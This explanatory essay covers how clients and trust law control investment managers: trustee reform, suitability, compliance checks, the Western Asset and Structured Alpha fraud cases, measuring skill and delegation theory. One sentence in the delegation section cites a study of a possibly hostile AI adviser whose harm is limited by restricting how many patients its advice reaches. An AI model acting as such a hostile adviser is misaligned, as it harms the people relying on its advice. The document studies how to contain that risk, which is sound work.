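The legal scholars John Langbein and Robert Sitkoff see this history as part of a larger change in how trust law controls trustees. The older method was to limit trustees' powers, so that a trustee who might sell land or buy shares unwisely could not do so at all. But as Schanzenbach and Sitkoff summarise the argument, limiting an agent's powers also prevents the agent from doing things that would be useful to the principal, which defeats the purpose of having an agent. Modern law therefore gives trustees wide powers and relies on fiduciary duties, which courts apply afterwards, to deter abuse.

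The older method of restricting what trustees could buy and sell caused few problems when a trustee's main job was to hold a family's land and pass it on. Sitkoff and Schanzenbach (2010) connect the modern reforms to the trust's transformation into a device for managing financial assets. The restrictions became a greater problem for trustees managing portfolios, who need to respond when prices or the beneficiaries' circumstances change.

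Later review is a good substitute only if someone finds out what the trustee did and can tell a bad decision from bad luck, the trustee has enough to lose, and money can repair most of the harm. These conditions hold fairly well for a bank that keeps records and has assets a court can seize, but less well for a beneficiary who never learns what happened or who needed the money before any compensation arrived.

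The argument is also stronger against legal lists than against limits in general. A legislature's ban on shares binds every trust in the state, including those that ought to own shares. The business owner's 70% cap on equities binds only her own manager, and she can change it if it proves to be a mistake. Private mandates still contain many limits, and the historical case against legal lists gives clients little reason to delete them.

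Section 9 of the Act lets trustees delegate investment decisions, which the older law generally prohibited, even for trustees who knew nothing about investing. A trustee who delegates must use reasonable care, skill and caution in selecting the agent, in setting the scope and terms of the delegation to fit the trust, and in periodically reviewing what the agent does.

Suppose the business owner leaves $1,000,000 in trust for her son, with her sister as trustee. Before hiring a manager, the sister should look into the manager's competence and fees. If the son needs $40,000 a year for university, the terms should ensure that the cash is available, and she should check from time to time that the manager is following them. Palkowski's *From Prudent Man to Prudent Machine* reports that a Pennsylvania court held in 2005 that a trustee who does these things is not responsible for the agent's investment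 decisions. The sister remains responsible for how she delegated, and the manager owes the trust a duty of reasonable care. The Act does not define "agent", which leaves open whether software could be one.

### What trustees did with their new freedom

The states adopted the reform in different years, so researchers can compare trusts under the old and new laws at the same time. In *Did Reform of Prudent Trust Investment Laws Change Trust Portfolio Allocation?*, Schanzenbach and Sitkoff (2007) used data from 1986 to 1997 and found that professional trustees held about 1.5 to 4.5 percentage points more of their portfolios in shares after the reform. The money came mainly from government bonds and other investments classed as safe under the old law. The proportion of trust assets held in shares rose by about 15 percentage points over the 1990s, and Schanzenbach and Sitkoff estimate that the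 statutes account for at most a third of this.

After the 2008 crash, some critics argued that the reform had led trustees to take too much risk, and wanted to bring back approved lists or safe harbours. Holding more shares is not in itself imprudent, so the question is whether the extra shares went to trusts that could bear the risk. The 2017 study therefore compared banks by the average size of their trust accounts, because a larger trust can usually keep paying its beneficiaries through a bad year, and those beneficiaries are more likely to have other money.

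The reform raised the proportion held in shares by 3.3 percentage points across all banks from 1986 to 2008. The next table divides the banks by average account size, with standard errors in brackets. The second set of estimates adjusts for lasting differences between the banks' parent companies, since a parent may set investment policy for all its subsidiaries.

| Average trust account at the bank | Change in share of portfolio held in stocks | Change after adjusting for parent company |
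|---|---|---|
| Smallest quarter of banks (under about $164,000) | −2.2 points (4.3) | +4.9 points (4.7) |
| 25th to 90th percentile | +3.7 points (1.3) | +4.2 points (1.2) |
| Largest tenth (over about $945,000) | +3.1 points (1.1) | +0.8 points (1.2) |

The middle group clearly bought more shares. Schanzenbach and Sitkoff conclude that banks with small accounts did not, probably because those trusts belonged in safe assets under either law. This is plausible, but the table supports it only weakly. The estimates for small accounts are too imprecise to rule out a large rise or a substantial fall, and the adjusted estimate is higher than the middle group's. The levels of shareholding are better evidence. In the years studied, banks in the smallest quarter held only 10% to 20% of trust assets in shares, while the top tenth held 45% to 65%.

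Trustees also seem to have managed the additional risk. With more money in shares, the value of trusts should have followed the stock market more closely from one year-end to the next, but it didn't. It did follow the market's January-to-September returns more closely, which suggests that trustees were rebalancing towards their target ranges during the year. The pattern was stronger in rising markets than in falling ones, perhaps because trustees who had to pay beneficiaries in a bad year had no spare cash to buy shares. This evidence is indirect, since the data contain year-end totals and no individual trades.

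The reform moved portfolios by a few percentage points, mostly at banks whose trusts could probably bear the added risk. The evidence therefore gives little support to the fear that trustees without a list of permitted investments would gamble. It doesn't prove that trustees chose the best portfolios, and Schanzenbach and Sitkoff don't claim that it does.

### When a manager misses the target

A manager's choices are harder to review afterwards when the client complains of carelessness rather than theft. In 2001 the pension fund of Unilever, the consumer goods company, took Merrill Lynch's investment arm to the High Court in London. Merrill had bought Mercury Asset Management, which ran about £1 billion for the fund. Mercury had agreed to a target of beating a benchmark by one percentage point a year, and not to fall more than three points behind it over any four consecutive quarters. From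 the start of 1997 to March 1998, it fell more than eight points behind.

Unilever's fund sought £130 million, alleging that Mercury had been negligent in running a portfolio too risky for the agreed target and in failing to supervise the person in charge of it. The fund did not accuse Mercury of stealing or of buying forbidden assets. Merrill replied that the three-point figure was an aim, not a guarantee, and that a competent manager can have a bad year.

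Merrill's defence is right as a general point. If results are roughly normally distributed, a competent manager who correctly expects to beat the benchmark by one point a year, with a tracking error of 3%, will still finish more than three points behind in about one year in 11. The chance of falling eight points behind over 15 months is only about 1 in 350, but with a tracking error of 6% it rises to about 1 in 12. A result like Mercury's is therefore evidence that the portfolio was riskier than the target implied. It can't settle the question of negligence, because a few of several thousand careful managers will have equally bad luck, and their clients are the ones likely to sue.

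To tell the two apart, a court would need to know how much risk the manager measured at the time, who looked at the figures and what they did as the losses grew. The court heard much evidence of this kind, but the parties settled in December 2001, before judgment. Merrill reportedly paid about £70 million and did not admit liability. The written target helped Unilever's fund, which would otherwise have had only a general complaint about poor returns. But other clients and managers never learned where the court would have drawn the line. Courts define this standard by deciding cases, so it develops slowly if the large ones settle.

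### Do advisers fit portfolios to their clients?

If advisers follow the suitability duty, clients with different finances and attitudes to risk should hold different portfolios. Foerster, Linnainmaa and colleagues looked for this pattern among Canadian households in *Retail Financial Advice*, a 2014 working paper that the *Journal of Finance* published in 2017. A 2017 summary by the asset manager Alpha Architect, also titled *Retail Financial Advice*, gives the sample as more than 5,920 advisers and their 581,044 clients between 1999 and 2012. Canada's "know your client" rules required advisers to collect information about their clients, so the researchers could compare the recorded traits with the portfolios.

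In the published version, clients' risk tolerance, age, income, investment horizon and other characteristics together explained only about 12% of the variation in how much they held in risky assets. Adding the adviser's identity raised the figure to about 30%, so knowing who the adviser was helped more in predicting a client's portfolio than knowing the client's characteristics.

Part of the 12% may reflect crude measurement. A questionnaire that sorts people into a few levels of risk tolerance will miss differences between them, and an adviser who has met the client may know things the form doesn't record. Clients may also choose advisers who think as they do, which would make advisers look more influential than they are. But when Foerster and colleagues compared the same clients before and after a change of adviser, the adviser's influence remained considerable.

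Many advisers may have been sincere, recommending to everyone what they believed in themselves. An adviser's personal portfolio was a good predictor of the clients' portfolios, even after the researchers controlled for the clients' characteristics. If the advisers were sincere, disclosing conflicts of interest would not have helped much, because the failure was one of care more than of loyalty. The average client paid more than 2.7% a year in fees, enough to cancel all the extra return she could expect from the additional risk her adviser had encouraged her to take. Clients do not seem to want the same advice as everyone else. Haliassos (2024) cites a survey of 1,026 German adults in which 97% expected advice to be tailored to them.

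Most of these advisers had clients who approved each recommendation, so the result may not carry over to managers with full discretion. The trust study found that portfolios varied with the size of the account, but it can't rule out the uniformity that Foerster and colleagues found, because it had only each bank's average. A bank that put all its trusts into one standard portfolio would look the same in the data as a bank that tailored every trust and arrived at the same average.

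Uniformity is also hard to detect one client at a time. An adviser with a completed questionnaire could probably justify a portfolio with 70% in equities for many clients. The problem appears only when someone compares all of the adviser's clients and notices that the cautious retiree and the young surgeon own nearly the same funds.

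## How are managers supervised, and does it work?

Checking a trade against a numerical limit is much easier than judging whether a portfolio suits its owner, and large investment firms use software for most of the checking.

### One order and its checks

When the business owner hires her manager, the firm's compliance staff turn the limits in her mandate into rules that software can apply. They also record the type of every security the firm trades, such as equity, corporate bond or asset-backed security, because the software needs this information to enforce limits such as a cap on equities.

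If the manager tries to move $150,000 from bonds into equities, as in the earlier example, the pre-trade check software calculates that equities would end up above their band and blocks the order before it reaches the market. It allows the $50,000 order, which takes equities to 65%.

That night the software tests the whole portfolio again at closing prices. This post-trade check catches problems that arise after a purchase, such as a rating agency downgrading a bond the client owns. In the morning a compliance officer has to find out what caused each exception on the list it produces. If rising share prices have pushed equities from 65% to just over 70% since the trade, the breach is passive, and the firm normally owes no compensation because nobody made a mistake.

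Now suppose the manager, with equities at 65%, moves another $60,000 from bonds into a fund that a data provider has labelled a bond fund but that holds shares. The manager's own trade has raised equities to 71%, so this is an active breach even though the software approved it. The firm has to correct the breach and reimburse any loss. *SEC and DOL Reach $21 Million Settlement with Adviser*, a law firm's account on JD Supra of a case against Western Asset Management, reports that this large Californian investment firm told clients it would reimburse a net loss from an error and let them keep a net gain. On those terms, the firm would pay the client $9,000 if the $60,000 holding sold for $51,000, and she would keep the extra $6,000 if it sold for $66,000.

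A firm with this policy can't profit from breaking a client's limits. But every error it admits may cost it money, which gives it a reason to conclude that no error took place.

### Custody and reports

The manager can usually trade the client's assets but not take them, because a separate custodian, typically a bank, holds them. The custodian settles the trades and sends the client its own statements, which she can compare with the manager's. Bernard Madoff's fraud, which collapsed in 2008, shows why the separation matters. His own firm kept the client accounts and produced the statements, so it could list trades that never happened, whereas an independent custodian would have had no such securities to report.

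A custodian mainly confirms what is in the account. The client and the manager have to judge whether the holdings belong there, and the client needs regular reports to do so.

In the EU, Article 60 of the delegated regulation that contains the suitability rules requires managers to send clients a periodic statement, normally every three months. The statement lists the holdings and their value, the fees, and the performance over the period, compared with a benchmark if the client and manager agreed on one. A client whose mandate allows borrowing gets a statement every month.

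Article 62 also requires a warning between statements. If the portfolio falls 10% from its value at the start of the reporting period, the manager must tell the client by the end of that business day, and again at each further multiple of 10%. The business owner would hear from her manager when her $1,000,000 fell to $900,000, and again at $800,000. But the starting value resets every quarter, so a portfolio could lose 9% in each of three successive quarters, about 25% in total, without the manager having to send a notice.

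The notice also depends only on the size of the loss, so a portfolio can fall 10% with every limit intact, or break several limits in a rising market without triggering a notice. Since a 2021 amendment to MiFID II, professional clients get these notices only if they ask for them. The UK's regulator relaxed the 10% rule during the crash of March 2020, when one notice after another came due, and the government later removed the rule.

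A private client's periodic report must also explain how the portfolio still fits her preferences, objectives and circumstances. A firm that carries out periodic suitability assessments must repeat them at least once a year. This review can catch a change that no software monitors, such as the business owner taking up her consultancy a year after signing the mandate.

### Western Asset and the security in the wrong category

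The case against Western Asset began with a privately placed security called a pass-through trust certificate. Its offering documents barred purchases by pension plans covered by ERISA, the US law that protects workplace benefits. Western Asset's compliance staff first entered the certificates as asset-backed securities, a type the firm's system did not allow for ERISA clients.

Western Asset made its first purchase, $50 million of the certificates, on 31 January 2007. The next day a compliance officer, following up an exception report from the overnight check, had their type in the system changed to "corporate debt". Outside data providers also described the certificates as corporate securities, so the change may have looked like a routine correction. It automatically made the certificates permissible for every ERISA client. According to JD Supra, compliance staff relied on the data providers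 and the trading desk to classify new securities and did not check the offering documents. Western Asset eventually bought $204 million of the certificates for 233 accounts, including more than $90 million for 99 ERISA accounts.

The Department of Labor's *US Labor Department and Securities and Exchange Commission reach combined $21M* is harsher, stating that the firm "overrode" a system that had recognised the ban. The SEC (2014) called it a coding error and found the purchases negligent. Either description fits the events, because the officer overruled the original classification but nothing in the published findings suggests that the officer knew about the ban.

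The firm's conduct after learning of the mistake is harder to excuse. In October 2008, 20 months after the first purchase, a former client pointed out that ERISA plans could not hold the certificates. Western Asset corrected the code and began an investigation. Staff searched client guidelines for keywords to see whether any prohibited the purchase, but missed the relevant guidelines for two accounts. In December the compliance committee concluded that the firm had breached no guidelines. It didn't discuss whether the error policy required the firm to tell the clients.

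The firm considered selling the certificates in early 2009 but held off because the price had fallen. It sold them that May and June for much less than the clients had paid, and told the ERISA clients in August 2010. In January 2014 it agreed to pay more than $10 million to the affected clients and penalties of $1 million each to the SEC and the Labor Department, without admitting or denying the findings.

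The software made the failure larger as well as faster. A person checking 99 accounts one at a time might have misread a few, but one wrong entry in a shared system opened all 99 at once. Every later check gave the same result as the first because they all read the same entry, and it was someone outside the firm who found the mistake.

Western Asset settled a second case the same day, over trades between its own clients. During the financial crisis some clients had to sell mortgage securities, and the firm arranged for dealers to buy them and sell them on to other clients at almost the same price. This saved about $12.4 million in market costs. Because the firm used the price at which dealers would buy, the buying clients got the whole saving, and the SEC put the sellers' lost share at about $6.2 million. In its manuals, the firm banned such trades for ERISA clients and required compliance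 staff to approve the rest in advance, but the SEC found that it had put too few resources into monitoring the trades.

Twelve years later, in June 2026, the firm agreed to a $100 million penalty for failing to take reasonable steps to detect an alleged cherry-picking scheme by its former co-chief investment officer, Stephen Leech. According to Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for June 2026* (2026), Leech placed orders by telephone and often waited until after the day's settlement prices were known before assigning the trades to clients. The SEC alleged that he assigned the profitable trades to favoured portfolios. Supervisory and compliance staff knew about the late allocations, but nobody with the authority to stop a senior colleague did so. Leech later pleaded guilty to obstruction over testimony to the SEC.

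### Structured Alpha and the altered reports

Western Asset's records were wrong by mistake, but portfolio managers at the US arm of Allianz Global Investors changed theirs on purpose. Their 17 Structured Alpha funds held more than $11 billion at their peak, much of it from pension funds. Each fund aimed to match an index, such as the S&P 500, and to earn an extra return from trading options, whether the index rose or fell. Such options strategies can lose heavily in a crash, so the firm promised to buy hedges.

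The Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* gives the terms of that promise. From October 2015, marketing materials told investors that the hedges would be 10% to 25% "out of the money", meaning the index would have to fall that far before they paid anything at expiry. A hedge 45% out of the money pays nothing at expiry unless the index has almost halved. Hedges further out of the money are much cheaper. The managers began buying them in late 2015, and from February 2018 their hedges averaged 30% to 50% out of the money.

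Investors who asked for evidence received altered documents. An Allianz affiliate produced daily risk reports, including "stress tests" that estimated the loss from a sudden market fall. The affiliate's staff had no stake in the funds' results, and the firm advertised this independence. But the reports reached investors through the portfolio managers. Gregoire Tournant, who led the team, and his colleagues Trevor Taylor and Stephen Bond-Nelson altered various documents before investors received them. Tournant and Bond-Nelson altered more than 75 of the risk reports, which went to six investors and to four consultants who advised about 35 more.

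| What the document reported | True figure | Figure sent to investors |
|---|---|---|
| Loss in a stress test | 30.82% | 15.41% |
| Loss in another stress test | 42.15% | 4.15% |
| Actual loss on 24 August 2015 | 18.26% | 9.26% |
| Distance of one hedge from the money | 45.01% | 24.71% |

The methods were crude. According to the SEC (2022), the 4.15% figure came from deleting a single digit. For one prospective investor, Tournant relabelled 31 of a fund's 576 positions so that options the fund had sold looked like protection it had bought.

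The firm told investors that it had three lines of defence against such conduct. The first was the business, which included the people committing the fraud. The second was the risk, compliance and legal departments. Compliance didn't have to review reports to existing clients, and didn't know that many of them were being sent. Nobody was responsible for checking that the hedges stayed within 10% to 25%, although legal and compliance staff had approved the documents containing that promise. Nobody checked whether the team was keeping to the lower risk targets it had agreed with its largest investor.

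In 2017 internal audit, the third line, noticed outdated risk figures in the marketing material and called for a thorough review. It gave the review to product specialists on Tournant's own team, whose pay depended on the funds' results. Several other colleagues had seen the managers changing numbers. Tournant and Bond-Nelson said they were fixing back-office errors, and the colleagues believed them because the back office did make errors.

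The pay arrangement made the risk attractive. The firm charged no management fee but took 30% of each quarter's return above the index, after making up earlier losses, and the team received a share of that 30%. Tournant and Taylor each earned $13 million in 2019. When markets crashed in March 2020, the funds lost more than $7 billion, and investors lost more than $3.2 billion of the money they had put in.

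Allianz's US arm pleaded guilty and, with its parent, agreed to pay more than $5 billion in restitution. Taylor and Bond-Nelson also agreed to plead guilty. The SEC's *Gregoire P. Tournant; Trevor L. Taylor; Stephen G. Bond-Nelson* (2025) gives the three managers' sentences, each including three years' probation. Tournant also received 18 months of home incarceration, a $250,000 fine and an order to forfeit about $17.6 million. He is permanently barred from working in the industry.

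Very little of this needed sophisticated detection. The firm's own records showed how far each hedge was from the money, and software could have compared that distance with the promised range every night, but nobody had turned the promise in the sales documents into a rule. Investors could also have protected themselves by having the affiliate send them its reports directly. The affiliate wrote the reports independently, but this gave clients little protection because the managers could edit them.

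### How long does it take to recognise skill?

The breaches in these cases could be established by checking whether an account held a forbidden certificate. Judging whether a manager is good at choosing investments requires statistical evidence and usually takes far longer.

The usual measure is the information ratio (IR), the manager's average annual return above the benchmark divided by the tracking error. A manager who beats the benchmark by two percentage points a year with a tracking error of four points has an IR of 0.5. *Exploring Classic Quantitative Strategies* (2022) calls a ratio between 0.40 and 0.60 quite good and a ratio of 1.00 over a long period rare.

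To see whether a record could easily be luck, a reviewer compares the average excess return with its standard error, the typical amount by which chance would move that average. Over *T* years the standard error is the tracking error divided by √*T*, so

*t* = average excess return / (TE / √*T*) = IR × √*T*

By convention, statisticians treat a *t*-statistic of about 2 as reasonable evidence that the result isn't luck. Setting *t* to 2 and solving for time gives

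*T* = (2 / IR)²

With an IR of 0.5, that is 16 years. The next table also gives the chance that a manager at each level of true skill will trail the benchmark over a three-year review, assuming excess returns are normally distributed and independent from year to year.

| True information ratio | Years for an expected *t* of 2 | Chance of trailing over three years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no skill) | Never | 50% |
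| 0.25 | 64 | 33% |
| 0.5 | 16 | 19% |
| 1.0 | 4 | 4% |

Even 16 years is optimistic, because that is when a manager with an IR of 0.5 would reach a *t* of 2 on average, and about half of such managers would still fall short. A client who wanted an 80% chance of recognising one would have to wait about 32 years. Out of 1,000 managers with no skill, about 23 would reach a *t* of 2 by luck, and they would probably use that record to attract clients. These figures also assume that skill stays constant, but over 16 years the manager may retire, or the strategy may stop working once others copy it. *Testing Sharpe ratio* (2019) explains that an investor comparing such ratios is comparing estimates, which become more reliable only as the record gets longer.

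More frequent reports help a great deal in measuring a manager's risk, but not much in measuring average excess return. The average over a year depends on where the portfolio and benchmark started and finished, so daily figures add almost nothing to the estimate. With 250 daily returns, a reviewer can estimate a tracking error of 4% with a standard error of less than 0.2 percentage points, if volatility is steady. The standard error of the manager's average excess return after the same year is four percentage points, twice the two-point advantage the reviewer is looking for.

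A client can therefore find out within months that a manager is taking twice the agreed risk, but may never find out whether the manager is skilled. Excess risk is harder to detect when, as with Structured Alpha, it appears only in a crash, because it barely affects daily returns when markets are calm. The client has to look for it in the holdings.

### What happens when clients dismiss managers

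As a last resort, the client can dismiss the manager. Dismissal doesn't undo past trades, but it ends the manager's authority, and if a custodian holds the assets, they stay where they are while the client finds a replacement. Institutions dismiss managers fairly rarely. Goyal, Tol and Wahal (2023), in *Forbearance in Institutional Investment Management*, surveyed 218 institutional investors in 22 countries. According to Alpha Architect, about 70% evaluated their managers at least quarterly, yet more than 97% reported holding periods of over three years for shares and bonds. When they did dismiss a manager, poor performance was by far the most common reason, although it is the reason with the least statistical support as a test of skill.

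In *The Selection and Termination of Investment Management Firms by Plan Sponsors* (2008), Goyal and Wahal tested whether these decisions paid off. They compared managers' returns with benchmarks before and after about 3,400 US pension funds and similar institutions hired or fired them between 1994 and 2003. A 2006 draft covered 8,204 hirings and 910 firings, according to CXO Advisory's *Hiring and Firing Investment Managers*. In 660 cases, they could pair a dismissed manager with the replacement and estimate what the client would have earned by keeping the dismissed manager.

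Institutions tended to hire managers who had just done very well, and the success didn't last. Institutional Investor reports that the dismissed managers and their replacements both roughly matched their benchmarks for the first two years. After three years, the dismissed managers were 3.3 percentage points ahead of their benchmarks and the replacements only one point ahead. The published paper makes a weaker claim, that excess returns after a dismissal are typically indistinguishable from zero. The safer conclusion is that switching gained nothing, even before costs. A consultant quoted by Institutional Investor put the cost of searches and trading at 2% to 5% of the assets moved.

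One would expect this pattern if luck explains much of a three-year record. Many managers with outstanding recent results were lucky, and many with terrible ones were unlucky, so both groups tend to move back towards the average. Scott Stewart and three colleagues found a larger gap in data on institutional managers from 1985 to 2000. Managers who had done well the previous year took in almost twice as much new money as those who had done poorly, and then trailed them by 1.9 percentage points a year over three years.

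Later work mostly agrees. *Choosing Investment Managers* (Goyal, Wahal and Yavuz, 2023) improved on the earlier design by comparing each hired manager with others the client could have hired for the same job. Across 5,245 decisions by 1,336 US institutions from 2002 to 2017, the chosen managers trailed the alternatives by 0.93% in total over three years. Public pension funds accounted for all of the shortfall, and for other institutions the difference was indistinguishable from zero. A personal connection to the client raised a manager's chance of selection by about 18%, compared with 29% for moving from the bottom quarter of past performance to the top, but connected managers did no better afterwards. A CFA Institute research digest (2017) also reports little evidence that mutual funds improve their later returns by replacing their managers.

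Some evidence is more favourable to managers. Gerakos, Linnainmaa and Morse (2016), in *Asset Managers*, studied institutional accounts between 2000 and 2012 and found that active ones beat their benchmarks by 0.86 percentage points a year before fees and 0.42 after. This is consistent with the hiring studies, because managers as a group can add value even if clients can't tell which of them will add the most. In private equity, clients may be able to learn more from past results. Purdue University's *Understanding the Role of Investment Managers in Capital Allocation* (2025) reports an expected excess return of 2.71% a year for funds from firms in the top quarter of past performance, against −1.92% for first-time funds. Yet investors were almost as likely to choose the first-time funds, perhaps because the successful firms couldn't accept more money.

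A client who can't measure a manager's skill can still review things that might affect it. Investment News NZ describes a report, based on input from more than 20 institutional investors, that recommends watching for changes in key staff, departures from the stated investment process and weak risk management. A reviewer can check these within a year, but the hiring studies don't settle whether dismissing managers on these grounds leads to better returns.

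They also leave out one possible benefit of dismissal. Wahal told Institutional Investor that firing a persistently poor manager can discipline the others. Comparing fired managers with their replacements can't measure this effect, because every manager in the data, including those who kept their jobs, worked for a client who could leave.

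## How much discretion should a client grant?

A client who may never find out whether her manager is skilled still has to decide how much freedom to grant. Economists have studied a simplified version of this decision since the 1970s, when Bengt Holmström began the work that led to *On The Theory of Delegation*. In these models, a principal delegates a choice to an agent who knows more than she does but wants something different. She can't use payments to align the agent's interests with hers, so she can only decide which actions to permit.

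### The simplest case

Suppose the right share of the business owner's portfolio to hold in equities, θ, depends on market conditions that her manager can read and she can't. As far as she knows, θ is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If the portfolio holds a share *a*, her loss is (*a* − θ)², so an error of 20 percentage points is four times as bad as an error of 10. The manager, who earns a bonus in good years, always prefers θ + *b*, where *b* is the manager's bias. With a bias of 0.3, the manager wants 70% in equities when 40% would be right, and 120%, using borrowed money, when 90% would be right. The example is Holmström's, as described in *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States* (Anesi and Seidmann, 2011), with the portfolio added.

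She could leave the manager no discretion and fix the equity share herself. Her best choice is 0.5, and her expected loss is

∫<sub>0</sub><sup>1</sup> (0.5 − θ)² dθ = 1/12 ≈ 0.083

She could instead grant full discretion. The manager then always overshoots by *b*, so her loss is always *b*².

Or she could let the manager choose any share up to a cap *c*. The manager hits the cap whenever θ is above *c* − *b*. In those cases the portfolio holds *c* whatever θ is, so the best cap is the average of θ over that range, which is (1 + *c* − *b*)/2. Setting this equal to *c* gives

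*c* = 1 − *b*

for any bias up to 0.5. The cap doesn't bind with probability 1 − 2*b*, and her loss is then *b*². It binds with probability 2*b*, and θ is then spread evenly over a range of width 2*b* centred on the cap, which gives an average loss of (2*b*)²/12. Her expected loss is therefore

(1 − 2*b*) × *b*² + 2*b* × (2*b*)²/12 = *b*² − 4*b*³/3

| Manager's bias | Fixed share of 0.5 | Full discretion | Best cap | Loss with that cap |
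|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.083 | 0.010 | 0.9 | 0.009 |
| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.7 | 0.054 |
| 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.5 | 0.083 |

With a bias of 0.3, full discretion is slightly worse than ignoring the manager's knowledge, but a cap at 70% is much better than either. The cap doesn't bind when the right equity share is below 40%, so the portfolio still responds to what the manager knows, though it holds too much in equities. Above 40%, the client gets a flat 70% regardless of what the manager knows. That is sometimes too high and sometimes too low, but it is right on average, whereas the manager would always choose a share 30 points too high. A floor would add nothing, because this manager never wants too little in equities.

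Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal delegation*, show that a single unbroken range of permitted actions is also best under more general conditions, provided the two sides' preferences are close enough. Their earlier draft, *Relational Delegation* (2004), connects the theory to companies where division managers can approve investment projects up to a certain size and must send larger ones to their superiors. CalPERS's dollar limits on private equity commitments have the same form.

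### When the client doesn't know the bias

The model makes the strong assumptions that the client knows the direction and size of the manager's bias, that she knows how likely each value of θ is, and that the manager has already done the research. The first matters most and is also the most doubtful when the agent is software.

A modest error about the size of the bias does limited harm. If the client thinks it is 0.1 and sets the cap at 90% when it is really 0.3, her expected loss is 0.063, compared with 0.054 under the best cap. An error about the direction is worse. A manager who is 30 points too cautious never wants more than 70% in equities, so a 70% cap has no effect. In *Tying the Politicians' Hands* (Laussel and Long, 2019), voters don't know which way a future politician will lean, and the best rule has both a cap and a floor, much like the equity bands in real mandates.

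Tanner (2018), in *Optimal Delegation under Unknown Bias*, finds that a sufficiently risk-averse client who is unsure about the manager's bias should offer every manager the same cap. Offering a choice of mandates and seeing which one the manager picks helps only if the client isn't too averse to risk. Fudenberg and Liang (2025), in *Friend or Foe*, consider an AI adviser that may be hostile, and limit the harm by restricting how many patients its advice can affect.

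The client may also have no idea how likely each θ is. *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) asks which rule gives the smallest loss in the worst case. For a bias *b* of up to 0.5, full discretion guarantees a loss of at most *b*², and no fixed set of permitted actions can guarantee less. With a bias of 0.3, the 70% cap has the same worst-case loss as full discretion, 0.09, which occurs whenever θ is below 0.4 and again when θ is 1. The cap is therefore better only on average, and a client who can't say which θ are likely can't count on that advantage. Setting the limits partly at random lowers the worst-case loss only to about 0.081, and few clients would sign a mandate with random limits. If the client knows only an upper bound on the bias, He, Li and colleagues advise designing the rule for that bound.

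Tight limits have another drawback if the manager still has to do the research, because an agent with little control over the decision has little reason to study it. *Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2023) finds that the best rule in that case may forbid the middle of the range. For example, the business owner might ban equity shares between 45% and 55%, so that a manager who had done no research couldn't default to 50%.

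When there are many decisions, the client can also limit them as a group. *Aligned Delegation* (Frankel, 2014) shows that budgets, quotas or rankings can make agents with different preferences all act as if they shared the principal's. Suppose the manager makes ten separate decisions like the one above, knows all ten values of θ, and must keep the average action at 0.5. A manager who wants every action to be 0.3 higher can't raise the average, so the manager's best option is to choose higher actions where θ is higher, as the client would. The client's expected loss per decision is 1/120, or about 0.008, whatever the size of the bias. This works only if the bias is the same for every decision, because a manager who wants to favour one company could still do so within the budget.

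### What limits cost a skilled manager

The delegation model treats every limit as a trade-off between information and bias. Roger Clarke, Harindra de Silva and Steven Thorley measured the information side for share portfolios in a 2002 paper, *Portfolio Constraints and the Fundamental Law of Active Management*. Their transfer coefficient (TC) is the correlation between a manager's forecasts and the positions the portfolio actually takes. It is 1 for a manager with no constraints and falls as limits stop the manager from acting on the forecasts. It enters a formula for the information ratio (IR):

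IR = TC × IC × √*N*

The information coefficient (IC) is the correlation between forecasts and outcomes, and *N* is the number of independent forecasts a year. A manager with an IC of 0.05 is right only slightly more often than chance, but with 100 independent forecasts a year has an information ratio of 0.05 × √100 = 0.5. At a tracking error of 4%, this manager beats the benchmark by two points a year, like the manager in the previous section.

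*The cost of constraint* (Capon, 2002) reports the coefficients that the three researchers calculated for some common limits. The last two columns of the table apply them to this manager, holding tracking error at 4%.

| Limits | Transfer coefficient | Expected excess return | Years for an expected *t* of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 2.0 points a year | 16 |
| Turnover of at most 50% a year | 0.73 | 1.5 points | 30 |
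| The same turnover limit, no short selling, and the benchmark's balance of large and small companies | 0.3 | 0.6 points | 178 |

On a $1,000,000 portfolio, the three limits together reduce the expected gain from $20,000 a year to $6,000, which fees could easily use up. The limits also make the manager harder to evaluate. With a coefficient of 0.3, forecast quality accounts for only 9% (0.3²) of the variation in results relative to the benchmark. A manager can forecast well and still have a bad year because the limits blocked the best trades.

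These figures measure only how much limits reduce performance, and only for a manager whose forecasts are good. If the forecasts are worse than chance, the same limits protect the client from most of the damage. Clarke told Capon that the paper was meant to show how much constraints reduce performance, not to call them unreasonable. Clarke and de Silva also ran an investment firm that stood to gain from looser constraints. A 2010 study of actual trades by Russell Jame found a smaller effect, with tracking-error limits reducing the performance of pension funds' trades by about 0.3 percentage points a year.

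A tracking-error limit can also leave the client with more risk than she needs. Richard Roll pointed out in 1992 that a manager who tries to beat a benchmark with as little tracking error as possible pays no attention to the portfolio's total risk. Suppose the benchmark has a volatility of 10% a year and the manager can add one point of expected return in either of two ways. The first has a tracking error of 4%, and its gains tend to come when the benchmark is rising, with a correlation of 0.5. The second has a tracking error of 4.5%, and its gains tend to come when the benchmark is falling, with a correlation of −0.5. The total volatility of the two portfolios is

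√(10² + 4² + 2 × 0.5 × 10 × 4) ≈ 12.5%

√(10² + 4.5² − 2 × 0.5 × 10 × 4.5) ≈ 8.7%

A 4% cap on tracking error can permit one portfolio and forbid another that has the same expected return and is much safer. This problem arises when the benchmark is inefficient, meaning that some other portfolio offers the same expected return with less risk. A client can reduce the problem by limiting total volatility as well as tracking error.

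### Why clients still choose narrow mandates

If limits are this expensive, it is puzzling that clients impose so many. *Delegated asset management, investment mandates, and capital immobility* (He and Xiong, 2013) offers an explanation based on a model in which the manager would rather not do the research and the employer can't observe the effort. The explanation doesn't require the manager to want a different portfolio from the client.

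Suppose a manager hired to invest in US shares can predict whether the market will rise with 60% accuracy without effort, and with 80% accuracy after careful research. If the manager may hold only US shares or cash, a bonus for being in the market when it rises rewards research, which raises the chance of earning the bonus from 60% to 80%. Now suppose the manager may also invest elsewhere when US shares look poor. Half the time, the manager has a favourable tip about another market, obtained without effort, and these tips are right 60% of the time. A manager who wrongly stays out of a rising US market may now make the same profit elsewhere. In a year when US shares rise, the chance of making that profit in either market is 72% without research and 86% with it. Research now adds only 14 points instead of 20, so the client must offer a larger bonus to motivate research and pay it more often.

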